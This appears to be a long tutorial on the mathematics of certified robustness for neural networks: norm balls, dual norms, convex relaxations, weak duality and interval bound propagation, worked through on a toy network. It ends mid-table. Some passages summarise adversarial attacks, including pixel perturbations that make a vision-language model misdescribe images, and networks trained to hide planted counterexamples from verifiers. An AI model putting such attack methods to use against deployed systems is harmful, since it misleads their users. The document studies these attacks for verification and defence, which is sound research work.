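# The Mathematics of Certified Robustness: Norms, Convex Relaxations and Lipschitz Constants

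## What a robustness certificate proves

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns a label. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a stated size can alter the label of one particular input. The proof covers every such change, whereas testing tries changes one at a time.

Interest in such proofs grew out of *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made image classifiers mislabel pictures by altering them so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples and made one for every sample they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hardly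 readable, but the networks still labelled 51% of them correctly.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the gap between chosen and random changes to the way small effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size a. Raising each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where its weight is negative increases every term, so the score rises by ε·a·n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and changes of 0.007, the score rises by 7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an eight-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

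Models of 2026 have the same weakness. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, attacked Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, using full knowledge of its weights. By changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, they made the model describe the main object of a different picture and deny that the real one was there in 38% of 469 image pairs. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how defences have repeatedly withstood the attacks of their day, then failed against stronger or better-tuned ones.

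### From a network to a minimisation problem

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks, which alternate two operations. A linear layer computes z = Wx + b from its input x, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants. Each entry of z then goes through a neuron that applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last linear layer produces one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Since each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero, the network is a piecewise linear function, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

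The margin against a rival class is the predicted class's score minus the rival's score. The prediction does not change as long as every margin stays positive.

Here is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, three neurons and two classes, A and B:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₃ = ReLU(x₁)

score A = 1.5 + h₃, score B = h₁ + h₂

m = score A − score B = 1.5 + h₃ − h₁ − h₂

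At the origin all three neurons output zero, so the network picks A with a margin of 1.5.

A certificate must specify the set of altered inputs it covers, called the perturbation set. This is usually a ball of radius ε around the original input in some norm. A norm measures the size of a change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single coordinate. In two dimensions, its ball of radius 1 around the origin is the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1.

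Verification is then a minimisation problem. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), formulates it as finding the smallest margin, M, over all inputs x′ in the perturbation set. If there are several rivals, M is the smallest margin over all of them. If M is positive, the label is the same everywhere in the set, because a rival can only win where its margin is zero or below. If M is zero or negative, some point in the set produces a tie or a different label.

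The set contains infinitely many points, so a verifier cannot check them one by one. Instead, it computes a bound that holds for all of them, which reduces the proof to a finite list of inequalities. *TorchLean* (2026), a system for stating and checking facts about neural networks in the proof language Lean, uses this reduction. Its checker confirms that the reported output ranges contain every output the network can produce on the set, then compares the lower end of the winning score's range with the upper ends of the others.

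### What an attack shows and what a certificate shows

Exact values of M are hard to get for large networks, so in practice people trap M between two limits.

An attack is a search for a low margin. The standard one, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the margin fastest and moves the point back into the perturbation set whenever a step leaves it. The margin at the point where it ends is an upper bound on M, because M is the minimum margin over the set. In the example network, the point (0.5, 0.5) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 0.5. The margin there is 1, so an attack that reaches this point shows that M ≤ 1 on the square. An attack that reaches the corner (1, 1), where the margin is 0.5, lowers the bound to 0.5.

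If the attack had found a point with a margin of zero or less, that point would be a counterexample that anyone could check by running it through the network. A positive margin does not prove that the network is robust. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that a network can look robust because the attack was weak or because its gradients gave the search no useful direction. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately built networks that mislead the search. They trained each network to give a preselected wrong answer at particular points inside the perturbation set and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every case where a stronger attack could still find the planted point, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks.

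A certificate gives a proven lower bound L on M, the minimum margin over the perturbation set. If L is positive, M is positive, so the decision is stable. If L is zero or negative, the certificate doesn't show whether the network is fragile or the bound is just loose. For example, if a method can prove only that m ≥ −1 on the example network's square, the bound is true but doesn't determine the label at the corner (1, 1) or at any other point in the square.

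When the attack's limit is positive and the certificate's is not, the input stays undecided. Better attacks and better bounds both leave fewer inputs undecided. Li and colleagues note that an attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists is also a perfect verifier.

### Soundness, completeness and certified accuracy

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every robust input. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "robust" is complete. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so its running time can grow very quickly with network size, and many practical methods give up completeness for speed. Some methods that add random noise to the input are sound only with a stated probability, such as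 99.9%.

Nobody gives up soundness on purpose, because an unsound certificate is a false statement. The scoring of the yearly verification contest reflects this. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. Eight of the thirteen tools still had at least one result that the organisers listed as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such result and solved 3,164 instances.

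These are software errors, and the theorem behind a method can be right while its code is wrong. Comparing tools with each other does not always expose the fault. Zhou and colleagues report that in the 2023 contest the verifier Marabou claimed success on every instance of a benchmark, and no other participant could refute the results. The results turned out to come from a problem in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues also found bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN by planting counterexamples.

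A network's certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that the verifier certifies at a stated radius. For a sound verifier, this is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) pairs it with an upper limit, the share of inputs that survive attacks. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained for certification on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The verifier α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. An image whose verification timed out might or might not be robust, so adding the timeouts to the certified share gives the highest value the true robust accuracy could have.

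| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| Wide CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At radius 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but that network may still be more robust because the ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap. Only more computing time or a tighter verification method could separate the ranges. Certified accuracy therefore depends on both the network and the verifier.

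The word "correctly" in the definition matters because, as Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate alone shows that a decision is stable, not that it is right. If the network misclassifies an input, the certificate guarantees that it remains wrong throughout the neighbourhood. A program that labels every picture "cat" is robust at every input and every radius. Certified accuracy excludes wrong decisions only because test images come with true labels, which inputs in actual use do not have.

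### Convex sets, linear programs and weak duality

Most lower limits on M come from minimising the margin over a set that contains everything the network can do but is larger and easier to handle. The minimum over a larger set can only be the same or lower, so the result is a valid L. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put a large family of verifiers into this form in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The larger set may contain combinations of neuron values that no real input produces, which can loosen the bound. Leaving out a combination that some input does produce could make it unsound.

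Convex sets are the easy ones to handle. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd and Vandenberghe, defines a set as convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a crescent is not, because the segment joining its two tips passes outside it. A search for the lowest value of a linear function over a convex set cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not the global one, as an attack on a network can.

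The convex hull of a shape is the smallest convex set that contains it, like the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around nails in a board. For inputs from −1 to 1, the graph of a ReLU neuron is a bent line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) to (1, 1), and its convex hull is the triangle with those three corners. A verifier that allows every point in the triangle therefore allows every point on the bent line.

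A linear program minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. With two variables, the inequalities define a polygon, and the points where the sum has a given value form a line. Lowering that value slides the line across the polygon without turning it. The last place the line touches the polygon is the optimum, which is either a corner or a whole edge. If every neuron in a network is replaced by its triangle relaxation and the perturbation set is a box, the smallest margin of the relaxed network is the optimal value of a linear program.

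Weak duality gives lower bounds on the minimum of such a program without solving it. Suppose we want the cheapest diet that supplies at least 4 units of protein and 6 of energy. Rice and beans both cost 1 euro a kilo. A kilo of rice supplies 1 unit of protein and 3 of energy, and a kilo of beans supplies 2 of protein and 1 of energy. If we price protein at 0.4 euros a unit and energy at 0.2, the nutrients in a kilo of rice are worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 euro, and those in a kilo of beans are worth 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 euro. Neither food's nutrients are worth more than the food costs, so any diet that meets the needs must cost at least as much as the required nutrients are worth, which is 4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.8 euros. A diet of 1.6 kilos of rice and 1.2 of beans costs exactly 2.8 euros, so that is the minimum.

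Worse prices still give a valid bound. Pricing protein at 0.5 and energy at 0 proves that the diet costs at least 2 euros. By weak duality, any prices that do not overvalue a food give a lower bound on the cost of every possible diet. A verifier can therefore stop searching for good prices (called dual variables) at any moment and still have a sound bound. Checking the bound takes only multiplication and addition. For linear programs that have an optimum, the best prices give a bound equal to that optimum, as they did here, but for the original network problem a gap can remain between the best bound and the true optimum.

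### The exact answer for the example network

The example network has so few neurons that its margin reduces to a short formula.

Start with x₁ ≥ 0, where h₃ = x₁. If |x₂| ≤ x₁, both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are at least zero, so h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁ and the margin is 1.5 + x₁ − 2x₁ = 1.5 − x₁. If |x₂| is larger than x₁, only one of the two neurons is on. It contributes x₁ + |x₂|, and the margin is 1.5 + x₁ − x₁ − |x₂| = 1.5 − |x₂|. The two cases combine into

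m = 1.5 − max(x₁, |x₂|) for x₁ ≥ 0.

For negative x₁ the third neuron outputs zero. The inputs of the first two add up to 2x₁, a negative number, so they cannot both be positive, and the larger of them is x₁ + |x₂|. Hence

m = 1.5 − max(0, x₁ + |x₂|) for x₁ < 0.

On the square of radius 1, neither maximum can exceed 1, and the first reaches 1 at points such as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The smallest margin is therefore M = 0.5. The attack that stopped at (1, 1) had found the true minimum, but the attack alone could not have confirmed this.

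The formulas also give the robust radius, the distance from the origin to the nearest input where A no longer wins. A's margin is zero or less only if x₁ ≥ 1.5 or |x₂| ≥ 1.5, so any such input is at least 1.5 from the origin in both the ℓ∞ norm (the largest change in any coordinate) and the ℓ2 norm (straight-line distance). One such input, (1.5, 0), is exactly 1.5 away in both norms, so the robust radius is 1.5 in each.

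A verifier is given only the weights, the constant 1.5 and the perturbation set, not these formulas, and each of the three neurons is on at some points of the square and off at others. The margin stays up because the inputs of the first two neurons always add up to twice the input of the third. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses a similar link to build test cases. The inputs of two paired neurons add up to a fixed positive number, 2γ, so at every point at least one of them is γ or more, although either neuron alone may be off. This guarantees a margin of at least γ. A verifier has to work that out from the weights, and one that bounds each neuron separately can miss it.

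## Choosing a norm and a radius

The example network keeps its decision under every change smaller than 1.5 in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. With two inputs, the choice of norm makes little difference. For a small colour photograph, which has 3,072 inputs, two certificates with similar-looking radii in different norms can cover sets that barely overlap. To interpret a radius, the reader needs to know the norm and the units of the input.

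### Three norms and their balls

Let v be a change to an input with d coordinates. Its ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. All three belong to one family,

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |v_d|ᵖ)^(1/p) for p ≥ 1,

with ℓ∞ as the limit when p grows without end. The ball of radius ε around x₀ contains every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε. In two dimensions, the unit ball around the origin is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞. The diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, and all three touch at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

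### The minimum of a linear function over a ball

Most of the bounds in later sections come down to one small problem, which is to find the lowest value of a linear function a·x = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d on a ball. The answer is a formula:

minimum of a·x over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε = a·x₀ − ε‖a‖*

Here ‖a‖* is the dual norm of a, the largest value that a·v takes when v ranges over the unit ball.

Hölder's inequality tells us which norm that is. It holds for any p and q above 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1:

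|a·v| ≤ ‖a‖_q ‖v‖ₚ

To prove the inequality, we can scale a and v so that both norms on the right equal 1. For positive numbers s and t, st ≤ sᵖ/p + t^q/q, because the exponential function is convex. Applying this to each product |vᵢ||aᵢ| and adding up gives a sum of at most 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the remaining case, p = 1 and q = ∞, the inequality holds because every |aᵢ| is at most ‖a‖∞.

On the unit ℓp ball, the maximum of a·v is ‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the ℓ∞ ball, setting each vᵢ to the sign of aᵢ gives ‖a‖₁. In the ℓ1 ball, setting vᵢ to the sign of aᵢ at one coordinate where |aᵢ| is largest, and to 0 elsewhere, gives ‖a‖∞. In the ℓ2 ball, taking v = a/‖a‖₂ gives ‖a‖₂. So ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

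Let x = x₀ + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that a·x = a·x₀ + a·δ. Hölder's inequality gives a·δ ≥ −ε‖a‖*, with equality at δ = −εv, where v is the maximiser just described. The minimum of a·x over the ball is therefore exactly a·x₀ − ε‖a‖*. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples using the ℓ∞ case, where n weights of average magnitude m have an ℓ1 norm of mn, and the ε‖a‖* term becomes εmn.

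In the example network, the first neuron receives x₁ + x₂, so a = (1, 1). Its ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms are 1, √2 and 2. On the unit ball around the origin, x₁ + x₂ therefore ranges over [−1, 1] for the ℓ1 ball, [−√2, √2] for the ℓ2 ball and [−2, 2] for the ℓ∞ ball. The second neuron's input, x₁ − x₂, has the same ranges, and the third neuron's input stays within [−1, 1] on all three balls. The true minimum margin is 0.5 on all three because they all contain the point (1, 0), but a verifier that starts from these ranges has more slack on the ℓ∞ ball than on the ℓ1 ball.

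### How the balls separate as the dimension grows

Two inequalities link the norms:

‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖v‖∞ and ‖v‖₂ ≤ ‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂

The factor √d is only about 1.4 in two dimensions, but it is about 55.4 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours and therefore 3,072 inputs. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the corners of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 lie at an ℓ2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255 = 1.74 from its centre. An ℓ2 certificate therefore needs a radius of at least 1.74 to cover every change of up to 8/255 to each input. The table shows what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another from the inequalities alone.

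| Certificate on a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ ball it covers | ℓ2 ball it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 0.141 |
| ℓ2 radius 1.74 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ℓ1 radius 4 | 0.33/255 | 0.072 |

*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) works out the case in the last row to explain why an impressive ℓ1 radius is weaker in ℓ2 than the paper's own target of 36/255. In the second row, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.65/255 contains no stored image except the original, because values in an eight-bit image cannot change by less than 1/255. The corresponding ℓ2 certificate still covers stored images that differ from the original by one step of 1/255 in any 1,296 of the 3,072 values, or by 36 steps in a single value.

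These conversions hold for every network, so they give worst-case bounds. A particular network may do far better, as the example network does with a robust radius of 1.5 in all three norms. But a method that produces only ℓ2 certificates has to rely on the conversion for other norms. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and certifies the majority label, is such a method. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) collects its CIFAR-10 results after conversion to ℓ∞. Smoothed networks had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at a radius of 2/255, about 25% near 8/255, and 10% at 16/255, the same accuracy as giving every image the same label.

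When a model has few inputs, converting an ℓ∞ budget to an ℓ2 radius loses little certified accuracy. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies classifiers of network traffic in ℓ2, but its attacker can change each input by up to 0.05, which is an ℓ∞ budget. Covering that budget over 14 inputs takes an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. One model's certified accuracy falls from 76.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05 to 69.4% at 0.187.

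A fairer comparison might give the two balls the same volume. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training*, proved that even then their overlap shrinks to nothing as d grows. For 3,072 inputs, the ℓ2 ball with the volume of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε has a radius of about 26.9ε. The square of a random number between −ε and ε averages ε²/3, so a random point of the ℓ∞ ball lies about √(3,072/3) = 32 times ε from the centre, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average, puts the shared part below 10⁻²⁵ of the volume. (The paper prints much smaller shares because its proof uses 2/3 where the average is 1/3. The theorem survives the correction.)

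Attacks do not pick random points, so Araujo and colleagues also ran attacks on CIFAR-10. None of the projected-gradient attacks in one norm ended inside the other norm's ball. Against a network trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞ attacks stopped at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.64, close to the 1.71 of the ℓ∞ ball's corners. Networks trained against one norm and attacked in the other still kept an accuracy of 37%, compared with 52% and 43% for the matched networks and zero for a network with no defence. The tiny overlap matters for what one can prove, but a defender loses less in practice than it suggests.

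### What each norm models, and where the customary radii come from

An ℓ∞ ball models a slight change to every pixel at once. An ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the change, which an attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in one place. A radius of 1.74 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white in all three colours. An ℓ1 ball models sparse changes. People often use it as a stand-in for the number of changed pixels, known as ℓ0, which is not a true norm because doubling a change doesn't double the count.

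ℓ∞ became the default for images partly because of how the other norms rank pictures. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 images. One 7 and one 9 lay only 3.21 apart in ℓ2, yet their largest single-pixel difference was 0.996. Changing every pixel by 0.3 produces a noisy but readable 7 at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. An ℓ2 ball wide enough for the noisy 7 would therefore contain the 9, whereas an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.3 leaves the 9 outside. Goodfellow adds that ℓ0 and ℓ1 can do better on other examples.

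The usual radii come from the file format, a rough judgement of visibility, and habit. For photographs, the ℓ∞ radii are whole numbers of steps on the eight-bit scale. The usual values on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255, and Ladner and colleagues report that a benchmark of small vision transformers in the 2026 verification contest uses 1/255. On MNIST the usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3. Such large values are feasible because the pixels are nearly all black or white, so rounding each one to the nearer extreme removes any change below 0.5. Araujo and colleagues chose 0.03 for ℓ∞ and 0.8 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10 so that the two balls would have equal volume. Both radii also match the largest values found in practice to avoid visible changes.

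There is less agreement on the radius for ℓ2. Work on networks with a known Lipschitz constant often reports results at 36/255, while work on smoothing reports a curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) tabulates radii from 0.25 to 2.25, and its figures for an earlier set of smoothed networks show why one radius is not enough, since the ranking of the networks changes with the radius. Certified accuracy with noise of standard deviation 0.25 is 60% at radius 0.25 and zero at radius 1, while with noise of standard deviation 1 it is 39% at radius 0.25 and 22% at radius 1.

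### How input scaling changes the meaning of ε

Many image networks standardise their inputs by subtracting each colour's average over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation, which is about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. A radius of 8/255 in pixel values becomes about 0.157 after this step. Someone who applies 8/255 to the standardised values instead has certified a change of only 1.6/255 in the pixels, a fifth of the stated radius.

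*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds its noise to the raw pixels and makes standardisation the network's first layer, so its certified radii are measured in raw pixel values. Standardisation also changes the shape of the perturbation set. It divides the three colour channels by slightly different standard deviations (0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010), so an ℓ∞ ball in pixel values becomes a box with unequal sides, and an ℓ2 ball becomes an ellipsoid. If input i can move by up to εᵢ in either direction, the minimum of a·x over the box is a·x₀ − (ε₁|a₁| + … + ε_d|a_d|).

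A radius stated without its units can mislead even without standardisation. The contest's traffic-sign benchmark lists ℓ∞ radii from 1 to 15, which make sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around any image contains every possible image. Data other than images may have no common unit. A benchmark for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts therefore gives its perturbations as percentages, from 5% to 40%, and allows only 2 to 16 of the sensor readings to change.

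### The case against norm balls

A certificate over a norm ball is useful if the ball contains the changes that matter and nothing else. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that norm balls leave out some changes that matter and include some that don't. Slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images look the same to a person, yet in the paper's examples the ℓ2 distance was at least 15.83 and the largest pixel change at least 0.87, both larger than any usable radius.

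To test the opposite failure, Sharif and colleagues paid 399 people to label images. Separate groups saw originals, altered images meant to look unchanged, and altered images meant to mislead people as well as the network. At an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, people correctly labelled 91% of the originals, 79% of the images meant to look unchanged and 36% of the misleading ones. At an ℓ2 distance of 6, the figures were 93%, 89% and 57%. These distances are more than three times the customary ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and its ℓ2 equivalent of 1.74, and Sharif and colleagues concede that smaller thresholds might make it impossible to fool people. The experiment is a reason to be wary of large radii, but the rotated images are a more serious problem because reducing the radius makes that problem worse.

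In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to the attacker that norm balls imply, who receives a random image and may alter it only imperceptibly. They looked for a real system that would limit an attacker in this way and found no convincing example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen, since the viewers don't mind. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. The simplest attack is to submit unaltered images until the network gets one wrong, and training for robustness often makes this easier. The CNN-7 network of the previous section, for example, was trained for a radius of 8/255 and misclassifies 43% of ordinary test images.

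One defense of small norm balls is that robustness inside them is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can crop, rotate and repaint an image can also change each pixel by up to 2/255, so a network that fails inside the ball also fails against this stronger attacker. This argument justifies norm balls as a test, but it doesn't show that a certified system is secure. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, see a risk in that inference because users who read "guaranteed" may expect more protection than a certificate provides.

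The most damaging objection is that certified accuracy assumes the correct label is the same throughout the ball, so a valid certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST with a network whose certified accuracy was 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered digits within that radius, some by hand and some with an algorithm that moved each image towards a similar one of another class, and asked 40 people what they saw. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones. The network kept the old label on 96% of the algorithm's images, as the certificate implied it would, but it agreed with the people on only about 60% of those images and on 12% of the handmade ones.

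This problem is not specific to one dataset. Let ε* be the distance from an image to the nearest image of a different true class. If some images of the original class lie further away than ε*, no single radius works. A radius below ε* leaves them uncovered, and one above it forces the network to mislabel the nearest image of the other class. Only a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would avoid this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task, because with one labelled example of each class, the nearest example would always have the right label.

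A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the correct label stays the same within it, and someone has to check that by looking at images. In one reported example, a change of 16/255, only twice the usual 8/255, makes a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. On MNIST, even networks trained to withstand changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often on the altered digits than an undefended network did.

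### Encoding rotations, camera motion and word substitutions

Instead of a ball, one can use a perturbation set that models the specific change of concern, such as a rotation. Each pixel of a rotated image is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, with weights that depend on the angle θ. Because θ is the only parameter, the perturbation set is a curve through the space of images. A verifier can either treat the rotation as extra layers in front of the network, with θ as the input, or compute the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the range of angles and check the network on the resulting box.

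Rotating the example network's input (1, 0) about the origin by up to 30 degrees either way traces the arc of points (cos θ, sin θ). The smallest box around this arc has x₁ between 0.866 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. The margin here is 1.5 − max(x₁, |x₂|), which is at least 0.5 on the whole box, so the network predicts class A for every rotation in this range. An ℓ∞ ball around (1, 0) needs a radius of 0.5 to contain the arc. That ball includes (1.5, 0), where the margin is zero, so the ball cannot be certified. The box still includes points that no rotation produces, such as its corner (1, 0.5). Splitting the range of angles and boxing each part separately trims such corners.

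The contest benchmark MetaRoom uses boxes of this kind for camera motion. Its images come from dense three-dimensional maps of indoor scenes, and the task is to prove that a network still recognises an object, out of 20 classes, when the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give typical movements of 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) along one axis or 0.00025 degrees around another. For each movement, the benchmark supplies the lowest and highest value of every pixel. This turns one degree of freedom into a box with 5,376 independent sides, and most points in the box are images that no camera position could produce. The resulting certificate is sound, but it covers only these very small movements.

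Another contest benchmark also uses a low-dimensional perturbation set. It joins a generative model, which produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, to the classifier under test. The combined network has 792 inputs, of which 784 are the fixed image and eight describe the shear. The perturbation set is a ball in those eight numbers, so pixels can change only together, in ways the generative model allows. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give such generative layers as a reason to care about ℓ2 certificates, since an ℓ2 ball is the usual choice for the hidden variables. The guarantee does not cover shears that the generative model cannot produce.

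Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, but a network turns each word into a vector. A verifier can therefore draw a box, at each position in a sentence, around the vectors of the word and its permitted synonyms. If a sentence has ten words with five synonyms each, there are about 60 million possible sentences, and ten boxes cover them all.

The benchmark safeNLP does something similar for whole sentences. It covers two safety-related questions, whether a user is asking if a chatbot is human and whether a user is seeking medical advice. Its makers reworded each relevant sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. They then represented every version as a point in a 30-dimensional space and took the smallest box containing the points. The verifier must prove that a small network gives the same answer throughout the box. Because the proof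 is about points rather than sentences, a new paraphrase may land outside the box and a sentence with another meaning may land inside it, the same difficulty that Tramèr and colleagues described. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into points.

Some manipulations leave the original material unchanged, so bounding a perturbation does not capture them. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) credits the work on synonyms but observes that people who spread disinformation often reuse authentic material in a false context. A real photograph with a misleading caption, for example, has a perturbation of zero in every norm. A specification that covers this case would have to relate the claim to its evidence and context, and current verifiers do not accept such specifications.

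## Bounding a network with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds the margin over a perturbation set by computing a lower and an upper bound on every neuron's value, layer by layer, from the input to the scores. It uses interval arithmetic, a technique from the 1950s for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers. IBP is the fastest and loosest of the main bound-propagation methods, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026).

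### The procedure

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each box by a centre μ and a radius r, so that coordinate i lies between μᵢ − rᵢ and μᵢ + rᵢ. For an ℓ∞ ball the centre is the original input and every radius is ε. A linear layer z = Wx + b turns this box into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

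where |W| holds the absolute values of the entries of W. Each row of this rule is the formula from the previous section for a linear function on a box, so the interval for each output is exact, taken by itself.

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its lowest and highest outputs come from its lowest and highest inputs, and the interval [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any increasing activation, such as the sigmoid or tanh. The new centre is the midpoint of the output interval, and the new radius is half its width.

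The limits l and u on a neuron's input are its pre-activation bounds, which most of the tighter methods also need. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds allow it to be on at some inputs and off at others. Otherwise the neuron is stable, and it either always passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero.

Gowal and colleagues bound the margin between the predicted class and a rival directly, as a linear function of the last hidden layer. The function's weights are the predicted class's weights minus the rival's. This gives a better bound than subtracting the rival's highest score from the predicted class's lowest score. If a neuron of radius r feeds the two scores with weights p and q, it adds |p − q|r to the margin's radius, instead of the (|p| + |q|)r it adds when the scores are bounded separately. The direct amount is never larger, and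 it is smaller whenever p and q have the same sign.

Each linear layer needs one matrix product for the centre and another for the radius, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as two forward passes through the network. Computing the ends of each interval directly gives the same bounds but takes four products per layer. For comparison, the attack that Gowal and colleagues ran on each test image took 200 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points, and every step needs a forward and a backward pass.

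### The example network over a ball of radius 1

On the square of radius 1 around the origin, the rule for a linear layer gives the same input ranges for the three neurons as the dual norm did in the previous section: [−2, 2], [−2, 2] and [−1, 1]. All three neurons are unstable. After the ReLU, the intervals are [0, 2] for h₁, [0, 2] for h₂ and [0, 1] for h₃. The margin is 1.5 + h₃ − h₁ − h₂, so its lower bound is

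1.5 + 0 − 2 − 2 = −2.5.

The true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust on the square and IBP fails to prove it.

Folding makes no difference here because no neuron feeds both scores. If we add h₁ to both, A scores 1.5 + h₁ + h₃ and B scores 2h₁ + h₂. The margin remains the same function, but A's lowest score is now 1.5 and B's highest is 6. Subtracting these bounds gives −4.5, while folding first still gives −2.5.

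For a ball in another norm, only the first layer's calculation changes. Its ranges come from the dual of that norm, and later layers still use interval arithmetic. On the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, the bound is 1.5 − 2√2, or about −1.33.

| Ball around the origin | Range of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ at radius 1 | IBP margin bound at radius 1 | True minimum at radius 1 | IBP certifies radii below | True robust radius |
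|---|---|---|---|---|---|
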